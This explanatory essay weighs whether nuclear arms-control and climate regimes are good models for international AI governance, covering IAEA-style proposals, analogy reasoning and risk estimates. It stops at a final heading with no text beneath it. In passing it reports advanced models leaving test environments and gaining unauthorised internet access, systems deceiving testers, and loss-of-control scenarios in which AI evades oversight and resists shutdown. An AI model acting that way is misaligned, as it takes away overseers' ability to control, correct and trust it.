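# Climate and arms-control regimes as models for making AI risk a global priority

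## What is being compared, and who proposed the comparison?

Since 2023, AI researchers, company heads and UN officials have argued that governments should treat the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) as seriously as nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. Many of them have also proposed international bodies modelled on those in these fields. The best-known version of the argument is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", citing pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change.

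CIO Dive reported that more than 300 people had signed the statement at its launch. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, as did a few people from arms control and climate, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate writer Bill McKibben. Meta's leaders did not sign, and CIO Dive found no names from Amazon. The list is good evidence that many of the people who build AI worry about it, but weaker evidence for the comparison itself, because most of the signatories were experts on AI and few had worked on arms control or climate policy.

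"Global priority" could mean many different things. The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, and "alongside" may mean "equal to" or merely "on the same list as". Someone who wanted a treaty against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work) could sign it, and so could someone who wanted a few more research grants. The Center deliberately kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice a concern that many of them found awkward to raise. That is a reasonable aim for an open letter, but the sentence is too vague for governments to work out how much to spend. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't make it clearer, since governments handle those two risks through quite different ministries, treaties and sums of money.

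The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the one-sentence statement, which was all that the signatories had signed. The Center claimed in the headline that the extinction risk from AI was "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, added that it was time to "set up institutions", and that AI needed "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

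### How the comparison spread

The nuclear comparison had already appeared eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for the most advanced projects. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its AI counterpart would have authority over any project above a set level of capability or of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, require audits, and restrict how widely a company deployed its systems. Companies might begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and national governments would follow.

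Altman and his colleagues wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and to leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Developers working below the threshold would need no licence and face no audit. In the same post, they also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast the most capable systems improve each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. This proposal has little to do with the IAEA and is closer to arms control, in which states agree to limit the testing, number, type, spread or use of weapons.

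António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea within weeks. At a press briefing on 12 June 2023 (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*), he told reporters that scientists had declared AI a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", which was stronger than the "alongside" they had signed. He said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA because the IAEA has deep technical knowledge and some regulatory powers, "even if limited", though only member states could create one. He also doubted that fixed rules suit such a fast-moving technology, since norms agreed today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He preferred codes of conduct that governments and companies keep revising, with treaties for a few red lines such as a ban on autonomous weapons. These two preferences are hard to combine because IAEA inspectors work from binding legal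 agreements that change slowly.

By July his list of models had grown. He welcomed calls for a UN body inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart* (2023). The IAEA inspects nuclear material, ICAO sets aviation standards and the IPCC summarises climate research, so a government that agreed with him would still have had to decide what the new body should do.

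Guterres also did much to bring climate change into the comparison. In a January 2024 speech at Davos, he spoke of "serious, even existential threats" from runaway climate chaos and from AI without guard rails (World Economic Forum, 2024). That July he told a summit of Asian leaders that these were the world's two existential threats (UN News, *UN chief to leaders of regional bloc*, 2024). At Davos in January 2025, he said that nuclear weapons were "no longer alone" as existential threats (*Secretary-General's Special Address at the World Economic Forum*, 2025).

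He used "existential" more loosely than the 2023 signatories used "extinction". The AI dangers he went on to list in the 2025 speech were deception, disrupted labour markets, lost trust in institutions, harm on the battlefield and deeper inequality. A reader could accept all of these serious dangers without believing that AI might kill everybody. The two best-known versions of the comparison therefore differ in both the AI risk and what it is compared with. AI company heads and scientists compared extinction with nuclear war, while the UN's chief compared a broad range of social harms with climate change.

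Both comparisons were still in use in late 2026. On 17 September Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world had learned to govern (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). A candidate to succeed Guterres made a similar argument, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Amodei had earlier placed AI alongside nuclear war, but on 23 September he told the UN Security Council that governing AI was "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

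By then the comparison had powerful opponents. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA itself, opposed global control of AI in an interview that July, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. A week later, Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

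By 2026, AI was arguably a global priority, if that means attention from heads of government. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly high-level week, up from three in 2017. But raising concerns is easier than acting on them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that when Guterres closed the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November, he was still asking governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks, and gave them a year to do it.

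### The nuclear regime and the climate regime

In international relations, a regime is the set of treaties, organisations, rules and habits by which states jointly manage a problem. The nuclear regime grew slowly. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* recounts that in 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused, seeing an attempt to lock in the American lead. States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and keep it from military use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups, which the NPT does through a bargain. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before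 1967, could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties renounced nuclear weapons, gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, and accepted safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The two superpowers limited their own arsenals through separate treaties, from the first missile limits of 1972 to New START, which capped deployed long-range warheads and expired in February 2026.

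The United States and the Soviet Union verified those treaties themselves, by satellite and, from the late 1980s, with their own inspectors, rather than through the IAEA. The agency's main work is to check states that have already agreed not to have nuclear weapons, which matters for proposals to create "an IAEA for AI". The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made no such promise about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Their position looks more like that of the Cold War superpowers, rivals that negotiated limits directly with each other.

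The climate regime began with a scientific body. In 1988 the UN's weather and environment agencies set up the IPCC, in which scientists from around the world assess published research on climate change and report to governments. In 1992 states adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty with a broad aim (to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate) and few binding obligations. Its parties meet every year to negotiate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding emissions targets, but the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced that approach with pledge and review, under which each state sets its own target, reports on its progress, and submits a new target every five years. All share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and of trying for 1.5°C. A state that misses its target faces no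 penalty, and any state can withdraw, as the United States did for the second time in January 2026.

### Which institutions people want to copy

Two surveys organise the proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) starts with the tasks that need to be done internationally and outlines four bodies to do them, each modelled on existing organisations. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the literature and identifies seven types of institution, grouped by function. The table combines the two surveys with the proposals of OpenAI and Guterres.

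| Institution to copy | What it does now | What the copy would do for AI | Where the idea appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assesses climate research for governments | Build expert agreement on what AI can do and how dangerous it is | Ho and colleagues ("Commission on Frontier AI"); Guterres |
| Yearly conferences of the UN climate convention | Bring states together to negotiate | Move states towards shared political aims and norms | Maas and Villalobos |
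| ICAO | Sets standards for civil aviation and audits how states apply them | Set safety standards for advanced AI and help states adopt them | Ho and colleagues ("Advanced AI Governance Organization"); Guterres |
| IAEA | Accounts for nuclear material and inspects sites | Inspect the largest AI projects and check compliance | OpenAI; Guterres; Ho and colleagues (same organisation, as a possible later task) |
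| Financial Stability Board | Watches for dangers to the world's financial system | Spot AI emergencies and coordinate the response | Maas and Villalobos |
| CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory | Pools money and scientists for shared research | Give safety researchers compute and access to advanced models | Ho and colleagues ("AI Safety Project") |
| Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Funds vaccines for poorer countries | Spread access to advanced AI | Ho and colleagues ("Frontier AI Collaborative") |

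Only three of the seven rows come from the nuclear and climate regimes. The rest come from aviation, finance, physics and public health, which suggests that people who design institutions find the comparison with climate and arms control too narrow. *Look to the Skies*, a Regroup Playbook newsletter from November 2026, argues explicitly for aviation as a model, on the grounds that nuclear technology was closed to the public from the start, whereas AI, like air travel, is already part of daily life.

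Some of the jobs also conflict. A body that spreads access to powerful models works against one that tries to stop their spread. The IAEA has had this conflict since 1957, since it both promotes nuclear power and polices it. The conflict is also part of current AI politics. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for both stronger institutions to manage AI risks and regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of compute.

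Governments have so far built the bodies that require the least of them. By November 2026 the UN had a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which correspond roughly to the top two rows of the table. Governments had only discussed the inspectorate. More than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, had signed a declaration that proposed exploring whether a new AI institution was needed.

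### Three claims in one

Hendrycks's press release combined three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the dangers are similar in size, that similar institutions would work, and that similar resources are warranted.

Judging the claim about size requires estimates of how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come, which the 2023 signatories did not offer. It also requires specifying which AI harm is meant, because the evidence that AI could cause extinction is different from the evidence that it could cause the social harms on Guterres's list.

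Whether similar institutions would work for AI depends mostly on practical matters, such as whether an inspector can find and count the thing being controlled, who owns it, and what rival governments would gain from a limit. The size of the danger matters surprisingly little. States share a dense system of aviation rules, for example, even though no air crash has ever threatened humanity. Someone can also think AI extremely dangerous and still reject the nuclear model. A *Foreign Affairs* article, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, takes roughly this position. It accepts that advanced AI is powerful and hard to control, but objects that private companies build it, that its components are much harder to track than nuclear material, and that admirers of nuclear governance credit it with successes that historians still dispute.

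Equal dangers do not necessarily justify equal spending, because how much safety an extra dollar buys depends on how much others already spend and on whether anyone knows how to use the money effectively. It is also unclear which spending AI should match. Governments pay far more to maintain nuclear arsenals than to inspect nuclear material, and the IAEA's whole budget is tiny compared with global investment in clean energy. Giving AI the same priority as nuclear weapons could therefore mean giving it the budget of an inspectorate or that of an arms programme.

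## What can a historical analogy show?

Most people who call for "an IAEA for AI" are arguing from analogy. They take two cases that share some features, point out that the first had a further feature, and conclude that the second will probably have it too. Medical researchers reason this way when they test a drug on rats. Rats and people regulate blood pressure through much the same hormones, so a drug that lowers it in rats has a fair chance of working in people. Shared features support such a conclusion only if they helped cause the result in the first case, so the fact that rats and people both have two ears is no reason to expect the drug to work.

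### The inspection argument, step by step

Written out in full, the argument for inspecting AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear technology is dangerous and has civilian uses.
2. International inspection limited the spread of nuclear weapons.
3. Advanced AI is also dangerous and has civilian uses.
4. Inspection limited the spread of nuclear weapons *because* nuclear technology is dangerous and has civilian uses.
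5. Therefore, inspection would limit dangerous AI.

The argument depends on premise 4, which people who make the argument usually leave unstated. The premise is only half true. The danger gave governments a reason to want inspections, and the civilian uses gave them something to offer in the NPT's bargain. But neither explains how an inspector could catch a cheat. Inspectors could do so because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, radioactive and hard to make without a large plant, and which can be weighed and put under seal.

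Dangerous microbes also have civilian uses, in medicine and vaccine research, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no global agency to carry out inspections, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*. Counting stocks would not help an inspector much anyway, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a single vial. So a technology can have both features in premise 1 and still be a poor candidate for inspection.

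Two words in the argument also change meaning. A nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly because somebody might use it, whereas part of the worry about AI is that a system could do harm that nobody intended. An inspector who confirms that a company is running the system it declared hasn't shown that the system is safe. And "limit" in premise 2 refers to spread, whereas many supporters of an AI inspectorate want it to restrain the countries already ahead.

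The argument is better when it starts from different shared features. Klyman and Piliero are critical of the nuclear comparison overall, but they accept that bombs and advanced AI models both need finite physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs and specialised chips for AI. In 2024 they estimated that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Premise 4 then becomes "inspection worked because bomb-making needs scarce material that inspectors can count", which is much more plausible. The argument now depends on whether chips are similarly scarce and countable, which engineers can at least investigate.

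### How leaders choose their precedents

Politicians rarely write out their premises. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the classic study of how they reason instead, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how Lyndon Johnson's government decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send troops to the South. An essay on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation describes that debate as ultimately a dispute over analogies. Many of Johnson's advisers thought of Korea, where American troops had saved the South in 1950 but had drawn China into the war by advancing too far north. Khong argued that this precedent helps to explain both why they intervened and why they escalated gradually. George Ball, an under secretary of state, thought Vietnam looked more like the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government, a UN mandate for its defence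 and an enemy that invaded openly across a border, and that none of this was true of South Vietnam, but his colleagues continued to rely on the Korean analogy.

Khong's explanation was psychological. People tend to pick precedents that come easily to mind and look similar on the surface, and then discount the evidence against them. The atomic bomb comes easily to mind in the AI industry. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval published in Russian, Amodei recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the bomb. He may still be right about the danger, but his attachment to the story is a reason to check the comparison more carefully.

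Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by the aspect of the technology each emphasises, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025). He describes five stages at which metaphors can shape policy, including innovation, academic research, the regulatory agenda and the terms of the policy debate. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives two competing labels for AI, "critical strategic asset" and "generally enabling technology". Maas regards neither as strictly right or wrong. However, a ministry that sees AI as a strategic asset will probably think of export controls, while one that sees it as an enabling technology will probably think of training grants.

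It is hard to tell how often a metaphor shapes a policy preference and how often it only justifies one. A minister who already wants export controls may call AI a strategic asset to support them. Historians have the same difficulty with Johnson's advisers, who may have cited Korea to justify a war they already favoured. Either way, the choice of metaphors has narrowed considerably. By September 2026, Gibbons judged that the comparison with nuclear weapons had prevailed over more than fifty others.

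### Which differences matter

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and conclude that the differences are more significant. But counting them doesn't settle much. One listed difference, that AI can resemble human intelligence, is striking but has no obvious bearing on whether an inspector could find a data centre. The table gives the differences that would affect an inspectorate.

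| How AI differs, according to Klyman and Piliero | What this would mean for inspectors |
|---|---|
| Nothing separates peaceful from harmful systems: one that helps to design drugs could also help to make a neurotoxin | They could confirm what a developer has built, but not what people will do with it |
| Anyone can copy an openly released model, and removing its safeguards is cheap | They would have to do their work before release |
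| Private companies lead: in 2023 they built 51 notable models, and governments built two | Governments would first have to make their own companies cooperate |
| AI is becoming much cheaper | The number of developers to inspect would keep growing |
| AI has not yet caused mass deaths | Governments would find it harder to win support for intrusive visits |

Klyman and Piliero overstate one of these contrasts. They describe enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium as steps with no peaceful purpose. But France reprocesses spent fuel for civilian reactors, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb fuel, which is why Iran's enrichment programme worried other governments for two decades. Nuclear inspectors therefore also have to deal with dual-use equipment, and they manage because they can measure how enriched a sample is. Nobody has a comparable measure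 of how harmful an AI model is, so a narrower contrast still holds.

Other critics object mainly that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across the whole economy, as electricity is. For that reason, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy. This is a strong objection to any plan for keeping AI away from whole countries, which would lose far more by going without AI than they do by going without plutonium. It's a weaker objection to the agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023, which would have dealt only with projects above a high threshold. Inspectors could visit a few dozen of the largest data centres without monitoring everyday uses of AI, such as a hospital's use of it to read scans.

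The absence of mass deaths matters more for politics than for inspection. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported advanced models leaving their test environments and gaining unauthorised access to the internet. These reports alarmed Washington, but the article describes the incidents as unlikely to sustain the political pressure that a lasting system of oversight needs, because they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives.

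Klyman and Piliero prefer to borrow from agreements that restrict how states behave rather than the technology itself. Their examples include the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships, and the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They suggest a similar joint statement on the use of AI in influence operations. These are also analogies and have to pass the same test. A captain can see when a ship comes too close, but a government that discovers thousands of fake accounts often can't tell who is running them. Their suggestion that states give notice of large training runs, as navies give notice of dangerous manoeuvres, fits better because a run that fills a whole data centre is at least a physical event in a known place.

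### Did nuclear governance succeed?

Premise 2 is also open to doubt. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine, but the *Foreign Affairs* article finds other explanations for why countries gave up their programmes. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees and access to markets with the threat of losing military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and Libya gave in to sustained pressure from the United States and Britain. Sweden and Switzerland thought the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil turned towards regional cooperation after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to get the bomb and succeeded.

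This weakens the case for inspection but doesn't refute it, because the causes overlap. American pressure on an ally works better when inspectors can report whether the ally has complied. A government worried about the cost of a bomb will also find it easier to give up the project if it can see that its neighbours aren't building one. Nobody can rerun history without the IAEA to measure how much the agency contributed, but researchers can compare at least fourteen countries.

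The absence of nuclear war is much harder to learn from, because it is a single case. The *Foreign Affairs* article gives more of the credit to luck than to the usual explanation of arms control talks, hotlines, warnings and carefully designed deterrence. Most of its evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear presence there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the article, warns in its headline that luck can run out.

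The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one (0.99⁸¹). At 0.1% a year, the figure would be 92%. Cutting the annual risk to a tenth therefore makes the history we have only about twice as likely. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one, before taking the near misses into account. Even if the risk was low, fear of retaliation may have kept it low, rather than anything diplomats negotiated.

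The founding of the IAEA is a nuclear precedent that doesn't depend on luck. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* recounts that Altman cited the agency's successful creation in his testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. The agency dates from a tense phase of the Cold War, so bitter rivals can found an international inspectorate together. That conclusion is secure, but it is much narrower than the claim that the inspectorate worked.

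### Do the differences make the comparison useless?

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues that they don't. For her review, Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She left out any that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only wanted to extend existing agreements to uses such as AI weapons. That left 43 works, which she sorted into four problem areas:

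- the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control;
- international security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is a frequent model and also a frequent target of criticism;
- domestic safety regulation, where scholars look at how governments license nuclear power stations, investigate accidents and assign liability.

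Hatz finds that these scholars compare AI to nuclear technology for three purposes that don't require the two to be very alike. The comparison gives them a vocabulary, supplies warnings, and widens the range of options people are willing to discuss.

The vocabulary comes mostly from Cold War strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state dares to bid for dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it would need. Stafford and colleagues combine a model of nuclear rivalry with one of patent races. In their model, spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Borrowed terms can also bring unwanted assumptions. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing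 thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Someone who knows the vocabulary must still decide which term applies. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth first tries the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which rational players can reach stability if they meet repeatedly, and then decides that AI is more like Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and both may die.

Hatz cites Toby Ord's work on Soviet spying during the wartime bomb project as a warning. Ord concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, an AI project's key ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. A developer who postponed safety research until just before the breakthrough would have very little time for it. Even Gibbons takes one warning from the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly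 decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions.

A historical analogy can widen the range of options people consider. In the 1940s, physicists and officials seriously proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Their plans, including the Baruch Plan, failed, but scholars who now suggest international control of AI chips can cite them as precedents.

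Hatz is right that an analogy can supply a vocabulary and a list of options even when the cases have little in common, but warnings require more similarity than she allows. Ord's warning applies to AI only if secrets would leak from an AI company for the same reasons that they leaked from Los Alamos. They probably would, since ideas are easy to carry and researchers change jobs, but this is the same kind of causal premise that the inspection argument needed. The warning that an IAEA for AI would fail because nobody can weigh software likewise assumes that the original IAEA worked because it could weigh things. Hatz's selection of works also favours her conclusion. She included only authors who looked for lessons in nuclear history and drew recommendations from it, so it isn't surprising that they found it useful.

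None of this shows that institutions can be copied. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and reports that many of the scholars she reviewed think it inappropriate to replicate any single institution. Copying looks easiest in domestic regulation, where a government can license its own companies without a rival's permission, and Hatz describes the literature on it as quite optimistic. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also want governments to start domestically, though they consider this the harder and more urgent task.

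People who want international inspectors can still make their case, but they have to name the mechanism to borrow and show that it would work on AI. Mauricio Baker does this in one of the works that Hatz reviewed. He argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with a nuclear one, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods and institutions in advance. He got the idea for the method from nuclear history, but whether it would work depends on what inspectors can find out about chips and data centres.

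## Is the danger from AI comparable in size to climate change or nuclear war?

The answer depends on whether "size" means the harm each danger will probably do or the worst it could do. Climate change ranks first by probable harm because it is already happening. Nuclear war and advanced AI might do no large-scale harm this century, but either could conceivably kill a large part of humanity within a few years.

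| | Climate change | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Warming above 4°C, with failed harvests and regions too hot for outdoor work; few researchers expect extinction | Billions of deaths, mostly from famine | Extinction or a permanent loss of human control, if the most worried experts are right |
| Likely harm this century | Rising deaths and losses, worst in hot, poor countries | None, if deterrence holds | Disputed: anything from fraud and lost jobs to deadly accidents |
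| Timing | Already under way, over decades | Could start any day; the famine would last for years | Disputed: a few years to many decades |
| Reversibility | Governments can cut emissions at any point, but the warming lasts for centuries | Survivors could probably rebuild | Easy for a faulty product, perhaps impossible for a system that resists shutdown |
| Main evidence | Physics and measured warming | Two wartime uses, tests and near misses | Capability trends, experiments, incidents and expert judgement |

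### What the estimates rest on

Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and they can check their models against more than a century of temperature records. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. The harm to people is harder to predict because it depends on farming, wealth and air conditioning as well as temperature. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) projected 83 million extra deaths by 2100 on a high-emissions path that reaches 4.1°C. Other models would give a different total, but few scientists doubt the process by which emissions lead to deaths.

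The harm from a nuclear war is much easier to estimate than its likelihood. Scientists know what the weapons do from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and more than 2,000 tests. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that over five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, though that depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, which researchers dispute. Researchers have to estimate the likelihood of such a war from 81 years without one.

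The harm from AI and its probability are both uncertain. Researchers can measure how fast AI systems improve, and they have caught some systems deceiving their testers. But nobody has seen such deception lead to mass death, so anyone estimating that danger has to assume several steps that have never happened.

The most authoritative summary of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report describes how people could lose control of AI systems that learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, and adds that experts' views on how likely this is "vary widely". AI experts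 still disagree about whether the worst danger exists at all, whereas climate scientists disagree mostly about how much the planet will warm and how much harm that will do.

### The probability estimates

Several people and groups have tried to quantify these dangers anyway. The best-known early figures are the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 10% from AI, and at about 0.1% each from nuclear war and climate change. The last two figures look low because he counted only extinction and permanent collapse, so a war that killed two billion people wouldn't count if civilisation later recovered. Ord was writing before ChatGPT, and his estimates now matter mainly as history, because they helped persuade many people that AI was the largest risk.

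The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large attempt to compare the risks systematically. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022. Participants were either experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

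*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance, according to DailyAI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists other rounds of the same survey in 2016, 2022 and 2024.

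The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. When LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) came out, the panel had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives panel members' views from 19 May to 10 June 2026. They considered two futures, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

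All the figures in the table are medians except Ord's.

| Who, and when | What they estimated | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |
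| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly bad outcome | 5% or more | Not asked |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Not asked separately |

Both of the tournament's groups thought AI was roughly five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity, although their estimates differed by a factor of eight for AI and seven for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease too, so some of the disagreement about AI reflects how dangerous people think the world is in general. The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is therefore probably more informative than the estimates themselves, although the experts' ratio compares the answers of AI specialists with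 those of nuclear specialists.

The order changes for catastrophes short of extinction. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. This is consistent with their view of extinction, since a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors in remote countries, while an AI system that had escaped human control might be harder to survive.

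A rough calculation puts climate change on the same scale as AI and nuclear war. The superforecasters' 4% chance that nuclear war kills a tenth of the population, about 820 million people today, amounts to 33 million expected deaths. The LEAP experts' figures for AI amount to about 16 million with slow progress and 82 million with rapid progress. Bressler's climate projection of 83 million deaths is about the same as the higher AI figure, though it assumes more warming than current policies now imply. The AI and nuclear figures are minimums, since many more than a tenth might die.

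On these numbers, the three dangers are broadly comparable in expected deaths. However, the climate figure comes from a model that researchers can test against data on heat and mortality, while the AI figure comes from multiplying a guess by a threshold. The LEAP experts also disagreed a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts on the panel's earlier questions came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

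The LEAP experts' estimates of AI risk depend more on how quickly AI improves than on anything else in the survey. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, more than to nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and all other causes combined. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to about 30%.

### Why the tournament groups did not agree

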